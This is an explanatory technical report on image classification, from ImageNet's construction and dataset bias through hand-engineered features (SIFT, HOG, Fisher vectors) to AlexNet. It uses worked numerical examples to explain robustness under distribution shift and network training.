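# Object recognition from hand-engineered features to convolutional networks and web-scale pretraining

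## Recognising objects in photographs: the task, the data and the scores

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that deals with naming the things in a photograph. Its most studied form is image classification, in which a program receives an image and a fixed list of class names (dog, cat, truck, plane) and returns the name that fits. Researchers have built such programs in three main ways. Until about 2012, the best ones used hand-engineered features, which are numerical descriptions of image patches computed with formulas that people designed. Convolutional networks then replaced them. These neural networks slide small learned filters over the image, layer after layer, and researchers trained them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Later networks learned from hundreds of millions of web images, mostly together with their captions.

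Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, use "object recognition" for both classification and object detection, but their yearly contest scored the two tasks separately. Given a street scene with nine cars and a dog, a classifier has to produce one correct label, while a detector has to draw a labelled box around each of the ten objects. A box usually counts only if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Almost everything that follows concerns classification.

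### Why the task is hard

A program receives a photograph as an array of whole numbers between 0 and 255. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford course lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), uses an 800 by 600 pixel picture of a cat. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which makes 1.44 million in total. If the camera moves a little, all of them change, but the picture still shows a cat. The light may also change, or the cat may curl up, hide behind something so that only its tail shows, or lie among leaves the colour of its fur.

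Comparing pixels directly is therefore close to useless. The lecture shows a portrait beside three altered copies, one with parts covered, one tinted, and one shifted sideways by a single pixel. All three are at the same numerical distance from the original, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

A badly chosen set of test photographs can hide how hard object recognition is. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) built a deliberately crude model from 96 filters, each of which responds to stripes of one orientation and width, roughly as cells in the first visual area of the primate brain do. The model had no mechanism for handling changes in an object's position, size or pose. On Caltech101, then a standard test with 102 categories, it still got 61% of images right after 15 training examples per category and 67% after 30, matching or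 beating the best published systems. Guessing gets less than 1% right.

They then gave the same model what ought to have been an easier task, telling cars from planes in computer-rendered images, and varied the objects' position, size and pose by controlled amounts. Accuracy fell to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Raising the number of training images per class from 100 to 1,530 recovered only 2.7 percentage points at one of the harder settings. Pinto and colleagues attributed the earlier success to the Caltech101 photographs, in which the photographers' framing limited where objects appeared and the backgrounds tended to go with the category. Their model was meant as a straw man, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a better model could do, but it shows that a model can score highly on natural-looking photographs with almost no tolerance for variation.

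### Classifiers, training and scores

Nobody has found a way to write down rules for recognising a cat, as one can for sorting a list of numbers. Programs learn from examples instead. A classifier is a function that turns the numbers of an image into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Li and colleagues give a toy case with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant:

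cat score = 0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

With a different set of weights for dog, the same four pixels give 437.9, so the answer is "dog". If the picture shows a cat, the weights are bad. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the right class gets the highest score more often. A modern network has millions of weights arranged in many layers, but it can also output a list of class scores.

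The images used for this adjustment form the training set. A program could memorise these images, so researchers measure its accuracy on a separate test set. They use a third set, the validation set, to choose between designs during development. The organisers of the ImageNet contest kept the labels of the test images secret, so researchers commonly use the validation set as a test set and report accuracy on it.

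The two usual measures are top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Russakovsky and colleagues explain the need for top-5 accuracy with a photograph that contains a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry", because labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much. Suppose a classifier's five highest-scoring classes for this photograph are, in order, apple, strawberry, lemon, fig and pomegranate. Under top-1 accuracy, the image counts as a mistake because the highest-scoring class differs from the label, even though the photograph contains an apple. Under top-5 accuracy, it counts as correct because the label is among the five.

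In symbols, let *d*ᵢⱼ be 0 if the *j*-th guess for image *i* equals its label and 1 if it does not. The strawberry picture gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the smallest of these is 0. The top-5 error is the average of that smallest value over all *N* test images:

error = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

Accuracy is one minus the error, and top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess. A network that puts the right label first on 38,000 of 50,000 images has a top-1 accuracy of 76%. With 1,000 equally common classes, random guessing would score 0.1% top-1 and 0.5% top-5. The organisers also tried a measure that penalised confusing a dog with a container ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the contest entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5.

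### How ImageNet was built

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), a project at Princeton, took its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words with the same meaning into "synsets" and arranges these in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a working dog and a dog is a canine. WordNet has about 80,000 noun synsets, and Deng and colleagues planned to find 500 to 1,000 clean photographs for most of them. The 2009 version held 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets. By August 2014 the collection had grown to 14.2 million images in 21,841 synsets.

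The photographs came from web search engines. For each synset, the team searched for all its synonyms, then for longer phrases (such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet"), then for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one search result in ten matched the synset, so they gathered more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average and paid people to sort them.

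Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, sorted the images. They saw a batch of candidate images with the definition of the class and marked those that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes depended on the class, because people disagree more about some animals than about others. Two votes for "cat" and none against gave a 97% probability that the image showed a cat, but the same votes for "Burmese cat" gave a probability of only 83%. Deng and colleagues estimated these probabilities by first having at least ten people vote on a sample of images from each class. Workers then voted on each image until the probability passed a set threshold. Independent checkers who went through 80 synsets found that 99.7% of the images were correct, although later researchers found considerably more errors in the labels than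 this suggests.

The yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, began in 2010. It was modelled on PASCAL VOC, an older competition with 20 classes. The ImageNet organisers chose 1,000 classes, none of which contained another. They changed some of these until 2012, when they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds and fixed the list. Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean the 2012 edition, as this report does from here on. It has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers collected new photographs for validation and testing, but used the same searches and the same kind of voting, so any biases this procedure introduced into the training images are also in the test images.

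### Typical poses and backgrounds

To get varied images, Deng and colleagues told workers to accept pictures even if they were cluttered or the object was partly hidden. They checked the result by averaging all the pictures in a class, reasoning that varied pictures would average out to a grey blur. For the four mammals they compared, ImageNet's averages were blurrier than Caltech101's. But Caltech101 was an undemanding comparison, given what Pinto and colleagues had found in it, and several steps in the procedure favoured ordinary-looking pictures.

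Photographers introduce the first bias, because they tend to photograph a given object in similar ways. Torralba and Efros (2011) call this capture bias in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. *OOWL500* (2021) notes that web pictures of dogs are often close-ups of faces, and that it is hard to find many web images with poor light or an unpopular angle. Searching by class name then favours pictures in which the object is the subject. When the contest organisers needed cluttered scenes for the detection task, they therefore had to write new queries such as "kitchenette" and "Australian zoo".

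The workers came last, and their influence is less obvious. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) tried to isolate it by rebuilding ImageNet without human judges. They searched LAION, a public collection of 400 million web images with accompanying text, and kept an image if its text contained the class name and closely matched the WordNet definition. In almost two-thirds of the classes, the resulting pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's, and networks trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on them. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to how little a caption determines about its picture. Someone who looks at the photographs while choosing will probably favour the standard view of a teapot, which is impossible when choosing by caption alone.

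One objection is that captions are unreliable and the new images may just be harder or wrongly labelled. Shirali and Hardt answer that CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, did about equally well on both collections. But the makers of LAION had used CLIP to decide which images to keep, which weakens this evidence. A separate study by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), gives better support. They repeated the ImageNet procedure to make new test sets and recorded how often workers accepted each image. That rate strongly affected the accuracy of networks on both the original validation images and the new ones. Shirali and Hardt found that the test sets with lower acceptance rates were also more similar to their caption-based collection.

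These habits can be measured in the photographs. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, plotted the positions of the labelled objects and found most near the centre and very few in the corners. They found that the box around the object takes up about half the picture on average. Russakovsky and colleagues, who averaged differently, had reported 35.8%, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC. Pose is harder to measure, but *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) gives an example from a study with the iCub robot. Mugs and soap dispensers in ImageNet mostly stand on tables, and when such objects turned in front of the robot's camera, networks trained on ImageNet failed each time they were tilted away from the vertical.

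To test the effect of backgrounds, Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of validation images, filled the holes by computer, and pasted the objects back at other sizes and places. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified 76.1% of the original images correctly. Its accuracy was 38.6% when the object was shrunk to a quarter of the picture's width and centred on its own background, and 8.7% when the background came from another image. Part of the first drop is surely due to the objects being so small. Object size stayed the same for the second drop, which suggests that the network had relied a good deal on the surroundings. Some of that reliance is sensible, since sea lions, for example, live near water, but it no longer helps when the surroundings change.

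### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is tested on. Torralba and Efros measured the effect of such shifts before convolutional networks became dominant. They trained simple classifiers to find cars, each on one collection of photographs, and tested them on six. The classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 out of 100 on ImageNet's pictures and averaged 34.4 on the other collections. When the task was to find people, however, the ImageNet-trained classifier scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 elsewhere, because two of the other collections were very easy. A difference between two scores therefore reflects both the unfamiliarity of the images and the difficulty of the new test, and later researchers have had to separate these effects.

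*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic from natural shifts, as most of the field now does. A synthetic shift comes from altering existing images by computer, for example by blurring the ImageNet validation photographs or adding simulated fog. The experimenter knows exactly what has changed and can set the strength. A natural shift consists of unmodified images that somebody collected in a different way, and the experimenter cannot list everything that differs. One example is ObjectNet, which has 50,000 images in 313 classes, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet. Mechanical Turk workers photographed the objects with a mobile app, varying the rotation, background and viewpoint (*ObjectNet Dataset*, 2020). "Natural" refers only to the absence of editing, so Taori and colleagues also count a set of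 photographs that its makers chose because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

A classifier is robust to the extent that it keeps its accuracy under such shifts. On several of these tests, recent systems do far better than those of 2012, but the reason is hard to isolate because the systems differ in several ways at once. An early convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs differs in architecture from a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and learns which ones to combine. If the transformer has also learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, then the amount of data, its variety and the form of the labels differ as well. Better models also tend to score higher on every test, shifted or not, so Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted images beyond what ordinary ImageNet accuracy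 predicts. Only comparisons that hold either the architecture or the data fixed can show how much of the gain came from new architectures and how much from more varied data. Even then, the effect of more varied data remains uncertain, because a collection drawn from the whole web may already contain pictures much like those in the test.

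## SIFT, HOG and the hand-engineered pipeline

The programs that won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 computed hand-engineered features for many small patches of a photograph, combined them into one long list of numbers for the whole image, and passed the list to a classifier. Only the classifier learned from labels. Each step made the result less sensitive to certain changes in the picture. To see which ones, suppose the picture is 500 by 500 pixels and shows a patterned mug on a desk.

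### SIFT: describing a patch

The most common patch description was SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe of the University of British Columbia introduced in 1999. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) set out the full method. To find the same object in another photograph, Lowe needed "keypoints" that a program would pick out in both pictures, whatever the object's position, size and rotation.

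The program blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each copy from the next, more blurred one. If *L*(*x*, *y*, σ) is the brightness at a point after a blur of width σ, the difference is

*D*(*x*, *y*, σ) = *L*(*x*, *y*, *k*σ) − *L*(*x*, *y*, σ)

where *k* is about 1.26, which gives three steps for each doubling of the blur. A blur wipes out details smaller than its own width, so *D* is largest in size where the image has a spot about as wide as the blur. A white disc on a black background produces a single peak, at the disc's centre and at the blur that matches its size. If the mug appears twice as large in a second photograph, a dot in its pattern produces its peak at twice the blur. The program therefore searches positions and blurs together. It compares each value of *D* with 26 neighbours (eight at the same blur and nine at each of the two adjacent ones) and keeps the point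 if its value is higher or lower than all of them.

Many of these points are unreliable because noise can make faint ones appear or disappear, and those on a straight edge can shift along it. In one 233 by 189 pixel picture, Lowe found 832 candidates, dropped 103 for low contrast and 193 more for lying along edges, and kept 536. A photograph the size of the mug picture typically yields about 2,000 points.

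To deal with rotation, the program measures the gradient at each pixel, which is how steeply the brightness changes there and in which direction. If the brightness rises by 30 from the left neighbour to the right and by 40 vertically, the gradient has a strength of √(30² + 40²) = 50 and a direction of about 53 degrees. The program sorts the gradients around a keypoint into 36 bins of 10 degrees, weighted by strength, and takes the bin with the largest total as the keypoint's orientation. It makes all later measurements relative to that orientation, so turning the photograph by 40 degrees also turns the orientation and leaves the measurements nearly the same. About 15% of keypoints have several peaks of similar height, and Lowe's program creates a separate keypoint for each peak.

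The SIFT descriptor is computed from a grid of 16 by 16 samples around the keypoint, rotated to its orientation and scaled to its size. The program divides the grid into 4 by 4 cells and adds up the gradient strengths in each cell separately for eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Because these sums don't depend on where in a cell a gradient lies, a line in the image can move by up to four samples and still contribute to the same cell. Small distortions from a change of viewpoint therefore alter the descriptor only a little. Lowe found that a single cell was very poor at telling patches apart, while a grid finer than 4 by 4 could make matching worse because it was more sensitive to distortion.

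Simple changes in lighting do not affect the SIFT descriptor. Adding 20 to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels unchanged. Doubling the contrast doubles every gradient, but scaling the descriptor's 128 numbers as a vector to length 1 undoes this. Light that falls unevenly on a curved surface is harder to correct for, because it strengthens some gradients more than others. Lowe reduced its effect by capping each number at 0.2 and rescaling, so that a few very strong gradients could not dominate.

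Lowe tested SIFT, whose descriptor uses no colour, mostly on images he had altered by computer. He rotated, resized, stretched and added noise to 32 images, so that he knew exactly where each keypoint should reappear. When he simulated tilting a flat surface by 50 degrees, SIFT still matched more than half of the keypoints correctly among 40,000 candidates. For solid objects, he put the limit of reliable recognition at a turn of only about 30 degrees, and changes in lighting were also more disruptive than for flat surfaces.

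Lowe's complete system could recognise an object from as few as three keypoints that agreed on its position, size and orientation. It found a toy train and a toy frog behind other objects in less than 0.3 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. But it recognised only the particular objects whose photographs were in its database. Two mugs with different patterns, for example, share few keypoints. Lowe suggested future research on features suited to whole categories of object.

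Researchers working on object categories kept the 128-number descriptor but often computed it at regular intervals across the whole image instead of at keypoints. Course slides from Inria, the French computer science institute, explain (2014) that these dense descriptors improved results for most categories, and that insensitivity to rotation was "too much" for many realistic collections. Most photographers hold the camera level and most mugs stand upright, so the direction of an edge helps to identify the object. A recogniser that used this information did better on ordinary photographs but lost some of the robustness to tilted objects that Lowe had built in.

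### HOG: describing a whole object

*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) introduced HOG, a method for finding people in photographs. HOG describes an entire object at once, using techniques similar to those SIFT uses to describe a patch. It starts from a window 64 pixels wide and 128 pixels high.

The program divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, 8 across and 16 down. In each cell it sorts the gradients into nine bins of 20 degrees. Nine such bins cover only half a turn, because HOG treats opposite directions as the same, so a dark coat against a light wall gives the same counts as a light coat against a dark wall. The program then groups the cells into blocks of 2 by 2 and scales the numbers in each block to a common length. The blocks overlap, since each one starts a single cell further along than the last. This leaves room for 7 block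 positions across and 15 down, and each block holds 4 cells with 9 numbers each:

7 × 15 × 4 × 9 = 3,780

Without the overlap, the 128 cells would give only 1,152 numbers. Each interior cell belongs to four blocks, so it appears four times, each time scaled by the contrast of a slightly different neighbourhood. Dalal and Triggs found that this repetition was important for good results, as were narrow bins for direction and fairly large cells for position. Scaling each block separately also helps when a shadow falls across half the window, because a single correction for the whole window could not undo it.

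A linear classifier gives each of the 3,780 numbers a weight, and together the weights act as a template of a standing person. The program moves the template across the image to find people in different positions, and repeats the search on smaller copies of the image to find larger people. The cells absorb shifts of a few pixels. But HOG has no orientation step, and the template matches particular edges in particular cells, so it fits someone who is lying down or bending over badly. According to slides from a Georgia Tech course, such sliding-window detectors work very well for faces and fairly well for cars and pedestrians. HOG separated people from background almost perfectly on the older MIT pedestrian database, so Dalal and Triggs collected a harder set, with more than 1,800 labelled people in varied poses and surroundings.

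Deformable part models, which Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues developed from 2008, use one coarse HOG template for the whole object and several finer ones for parts of it, such as a wheel or a head. Each part can move away from its usual place, with a penalty that grows with the distance, and the total score is the sum of all the match scores minus these penalties. The models could therefore tolerate a moderate change of pose, although each part still had to resemble its own template. Researchers used them mainly for detection. ImageNet (2012) describes how one team in the 2012 contest used them to locate objects after other features had narrowed down the possible classes.

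### From patches to a class label

The mug photograph is now perhaps 2,000 SIFT descriptors, or 256,000 numbers. A classifier with one fixed weight per number cannot use them in this form, because the fiftieth descriptor may lie on the handle in one picture and on the desk in the next. The program has to convert them into a list in which each position has a fixed meaning.

The usual solution was the bag of visual words. Before training the classifier, the program collects descriptors from many images and sorts similar ones into, for example, 1,000 groups. The average of each group is a "visual word". For a new image, the program replaces every descriptor with the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. In the mug picture, a word for a dark curved edge might occur 60 times and a word for wood grain 310 times. These counts barely change if the mug moves from the left of the desk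 to the right. They would also barely change if someone cut the photograph into patches and shuffled them, which means they lose much of the information about shape. The counts also give descriptors from the desk the same weight as descriptors from the mug. Spatial pyramids recovered a little of the layout by adding separate counts for different parts of the image, but this made the result depend more on where the object was.

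Counting also discards the differences between patches that share a word. Suppose the patches near one word have an average of 10 on some measurement, with a typical spread of 2. One image has three such patches, measuring 11, 12 and 13, and another has three measuring 7, 8 and 9. Both get a count of three. A Fisher vector also records that the first image's patches are on average one spread above 10 and the second's are one spread below.

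To compute it, the program first fits *N* overlapping bell curves (a Gaussian mixture) to descriptors from many images, and these take the place of the words. For an image with *T* patches, it then computes, for each curve *k* and each measurement *x* in the descriptor,

*G*ₖ = (1 / (*T*√*w*ₖ)) Σₜ γₜ(*k*) (*x*ₜ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here μₖ and σₖ are the average and spread of curve *k*, *w*ₖ is the share of all patches that belong to it, and γₜ(*k*) is the probability that patch *t* belongs to it. A second formula does the same for the spread. *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification* (Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink, 2010) describes the resulting numbers as derivatives of a probability model, so they show how the curves would have to change to fit this image better.

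A Fisher vector has 2*DNR* numbers, where *D* is the number of measurements per descriptor, *N* the number of Gaussian curves and *R* the number of image regions. Sánchez, Perronnin and Akata, in *Fisher Vectors for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization*, give an example with 64 measurements, 256 curves and 4 regions, which makes 131,072 numbers. A bag of 256 visual words over the same regions has only 1,024.

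The last step is usually a linear support vector machine, or SVM. Like the toy cat-and-dog classifier, it computes a weighted sum for each class, so 1,000 classes require 1,000 sets of weights. Unlike that classifier, it is trained to find the boundary that separates the examples of a class from all others with the widest gap, while allowing some examples on the wrong side at a penalty.

Whether the recogniser relies on the background depends on this step and on the training images. Wood grain gets a large weight if nearly all the mugs in those images stand on wooden desks and few other objects do, and a small weight if the mugs stand on all sorts of surfaces. Torralba and Efros make the same point about boats, which are nearly always on water. A classifier needs many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats before water stops being useful evidence, and no formula for describing patches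 can supply the information in those pictures.

### The contests of 2010 and 2011

In the official ImageNet results for 2010, a team from NEC Labs, the University of Illinois and Rutgers came first with a top-5 error of 28.2%. The team used SIFT and local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel's neighbours are brighter or darker than it is. A team from Xerox's European research centre, XRCE, came second with Fisher vectors and an error of 33.6%.

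The lower-placed entries all used SIFT, so the differences between them show how much also depended on how the descriptors were processed. The winning team also entered a version with only one of its two encoding methods, which had an error of 34.6%, slightly worse than XRCE's. A team from the University of California, Irvine, combined visual words from dense SIFT with colour features and had an error of 46.6%, though it trained on only 400 images per class. SRI International started with 1,000 SIFT visual words supplied by the organisers and had an error of 75.1%.

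XRCE won in 2011 with compressed Fisher vectors, according to the ImageNet (2011) contest page. The organisers later reported its top-5 error as 25.8%. The vectors needed compressing because, at four bytes per number, a vector of 131,072 numbers takes half a megabyte, and 1.2 million of them would fill about 630 gigabytes. Shorter vectors were a poor alternative, since Sánchez and Perronnin found in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification* that vector length affected accuracy more as the training set grew. Hand-engineered systems could therefore use more data, but only with more numbers per image. In 2012 the best of them still had an error of 26.2%, on a slightly changed list of classes, about ten points behind a convolutional network.

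### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The contest errors were measured on photographs that the organisers had gathered in much the same way as the training images. Torralba and Efros tested the same kind of pipeline on photographs from elsewhere. They first trained linear SVMs to identify which of twelve collections an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. The best one was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Different subject matter could account for much of this, since some collections favour city streets and others landscapes. But when they cut out only the cars from five collections, a classifier still identified the source of 61% of them, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech101 mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

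The six collections in their main experiment, SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC, ImageNet, Caltech101 and MSRC, all contained labelled cars and people. For classification, they trained a non-linear SVM on bags of visual words, using 500 images that contained the object and 2,000 that did not. For detection, they trained a linear SVM on HOG features, using 100 boxes with the object and 1,000 without. They scored the results by average precision, which approaches 100 when the program ranks nearly all the images or boxes that contain the object above the rest. The classification test had 50 images with the object among 1,050, so a random ranking would score about 5.

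| Task | Tested on its own collection | Tested on the other five | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, classification | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |
| Cars, detection | 72.4 | 44.8 | 38% |
| People, classification | 43.7 | 23.4 | 47% |
| People, detection | 71.1 | 45.6 | 36% |

These are averages over the six recognisers. Torralba and Efros report a 48% loss for car detection, but their own averages give 38%. Differences in difficulty between the test sets affect these averages much less than they affect the results for any single recogniser, because each test set has the same weight in both columns. Caltech101 and MSRC are a more serious concern, because they are small and easy and could exaggerate the loss. The car classifier trained on Caltech101 scored 96.9 on its own images and averaged 26.7 elsewhere. Without both collections, the averages for car classification are 38.7 and 22.6, still a loss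 of 42%.

The loss also varied with the training collection. On PASCAL photographs, the car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 36.0, the one trained on PASCAL scored 35.2, and the one trained on SUN09 scored 16.3. All three used the same features, type of classifier and number of training images, so the difference must have come from the choice of photographs.

Building a dataset also involves choosing negative examples, the pictures without the object. Torralba and Efros repeated the detection test with negative examples from all six collections. Scores for cars fell by 16% to 20% for the detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, which apparently mistook unfamiliar things for cars. The ImageNet detector's score did not fall, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the variety of ImageNet's negative examples.

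They also measured how many images from another collection it would take to replace one from the collection used for testing. For cars, one LabelMe example was worth only 0.26 of a PASCAL example when the test used PASCAL photographs. Accuracy rises slowly with the size of the training set, and they estimated that a modest improvement would take ten times the 1,250 PASCAL examples available. The same improvement with LabelMe would take 1,250 × 10 / 0.26, or roughly 50,000 examples.

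Torralba and Efros accept that poor features may lead a program to learn the peculiarities of a collection of photographs. But they point out that if a collection defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side. Their experiment cannot show how much the problem would shrink with better features, because they varied the photographs and kept the features fixed within each task. The training sets were also tiny by later standards. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) tried to correct the problem in the classifier instead. They trained on several collections at once and learned one set of weights shared by all the collections, plus a separate set for each collection's bias.

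Few studies directly compare hand-engineered systems with neural networks under natural shift. Taori and colleagues describe the standard models in their large robustness test as ranging from AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, to the much later EfficientNet, which suggests that they included no hand-engineered systems. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* is an exception. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built Fisher vector classifiers and tested them on photographs they had newly collected. The Fisher vector classifier in their main results fell from 35.1% top-1 accuracy on the original images to 24.1% on the new ones, while AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The Fisher vector classifier lost slightly fewer percentage points (11.0 against 12.5) but a larger share of its correct answers (31% against 22%), so which of the two looks more robust depends on the measure.

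Recht and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the scores of all their models. For an original accuracy of 35.1%, the line predicts only 18.8% on the new images, so the Fisher vectors did better than it predicts. However, the line cannot be right at low accuracies, since it predicts zero for any model with about 18% on the original images. The Fisher vectors were also a weak version, with a top-5 accuracy 17% lower than the published results from 2012. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), a later analysis of the same models, raises a further doubt. It leaves out one of the three Fisher vector classifiers because its pattern of right and wrong answers, compared with those of the other models, changed unusually strongly between the old and new photographs. The paper does not explain the change.

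## AlexNet and the networks trained on ImageNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, about ten percentage points ahead of the best entry using Fisher vectors. Researchers now call it AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, then a graduate student at the University of Toronto. It replaced the hand-designed descriptors and separate classifier with a single chain of layers from pixels to class scores, and learned the weights of every layer in training. The operations in these layers are simple enough to work through by hand.

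### Convolution and training on five pixels

A convolution slides a filter across an image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds the results. For example, if the image is a single row of five pixels with brightness 2, 2, 5, 3 and 3, and the filter has two weights, −1 and 1, the first position gives −1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 0, the second gives −1 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 3, and the whole output is 0, 3, −2, 0. This filter responds to a step from dark to bright anywhere in the row because the same two weights apply at every position. In a real network, a first-layer filter covers a small square in all three colours, and each layer has many filters.

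Next, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which leaves 0, 3, 0, 0. Without a step like this, stacking layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, which gives 3 and 0 if the neighbourhoods are pairs. A final layer multiplies these by two more weights, say 0.5 and 0.1, and adds the products to get a score of 1.5 for the class "mug".

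If the picture moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 2, 5, 3, 3, 3. The pooled values are still 3 and 0, so the score stays the same. If it moves one pixel to the right (2, 2, 2, 5, 3), the step lands in the second pair, the pooled values become 0 and 3, and the score drops to 0.3. Pooling therefore absorbs some small shifts, much as the cells in SIFT do, but not all. None of these operations handles rotation, for which SIFT had a separate step, so a convolutional network has to learn what a tilted mug looks like from its training images.

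Suppose the picture does show a mug and the score should have been 2. One way to measure the error is ½(1.5 − 2)² = 0.125. Backpropagation computes how this error would change with each weight, working backwards from the output. Krizhevsky and colleagues described it in their contest talk as "just repeated application of the chain rule" from calculus. The derivative with respect to the score is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The final weight of 0.5 multiplied a pooled value of 3, so the derivative for that weight is −0.5 × 3 = −1.5. The derivative for the pooled value is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, which passes back only to the position that supplied the maximum, where the filter covered the pixels 2 and 5. The derivatives for the two filter weights are −0.25 × 2 = −0.5 and −0.25 × 5 = −1.25.

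Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, the filter weights become −0.995 and 1.0125, the final weight becomes 0.515, and the score rises from 1.5 to about 1.59. The weight of 0.1 does not change, because it multiplied a zero. AlexNet's training used the same procedure on 128 images at a time, for about 90 passes through the 1.2 million training images, but it measured error differently. A last step, the softmax, turned the 1,000 class scores into probabilities that add up to one, and training raised the probability of the correct label.

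### AlexNet layer by layer

AlexNet takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, which is 150,528 numbers. It has five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for every output of the previous layer.

| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,848 |
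| 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,200 |
| 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 |
| 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,552 |
| 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,368 |
| 6 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
| 7 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 8 | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

The first layer's filters move four pixels at a time, which reduces the grid to 55 by 55. Max pooling after layers 1, 2 and 5 shrinks it to 27 by 27, then 13 by 13, then 6 by 6. A filter in layer 3 covers only 3 by 3 positions, but each position summarises a sizeable part of the photograph, so later layers can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

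Only 2.3 million of AlexNet's roughly 61 million weights are in the convolutional layers, because a filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image. These layers still mattered, since top-1 accuracy fell by about 2 points when Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers.

Layer 1 produces 96 outputs at each position, but the filters in layer 2 have a depth of only 48 because the network was split across two graphics cards. Graphics cards suit convolution because they do many simple calculations at once, but the ones the team used had only 3 gigabytes of memory each, too little for the whole network. The team put half the filters on each card, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. The two-card network had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower than a single-card network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer. Training took five to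 six days. It would have taken far longer with tanh, an older alternative to the ReLU whose curve flattens out for large inputs, so its derivative there is close to zero and the weights hardly change. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached the same training error six times faster than one with tanh.

With 50 times as many weights as training images, AlexNet could easily have memorised its training set. The team's main way to reduce this risk was data augmentation, which means altering training images without making their labels wrong. They shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a random 224 by 224 square, and flipped it left to right half the time. They also randomly varied the strength and colour of the light, which lowered the top-1 error by more than one percentage point. Lowe had written tolerance to lighting into the formula for SIFT, whereas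 AlexNet learned some of it from the altered images. People still chose which changes the network should ignore, but they did so by deciding how to alter the images.

The second defence against overfitting was dropout. For each training image, each unit in layers 6 and 7 had a probability of one half of having its output set to zero. Since any other unit might be missing, each unit had to learn a feature that was useful in combination with many different sets of units. At test time all units were active, and their outputs were halved to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

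### The 2012 result

AlexNet's top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. Five had the layers in the table above and learned only from the contest's images. The other two had a sixth convolutional layer and trained first on the entire ImageNet release of autumn 2011, with about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. The team then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on the contest's 1,000 classes.

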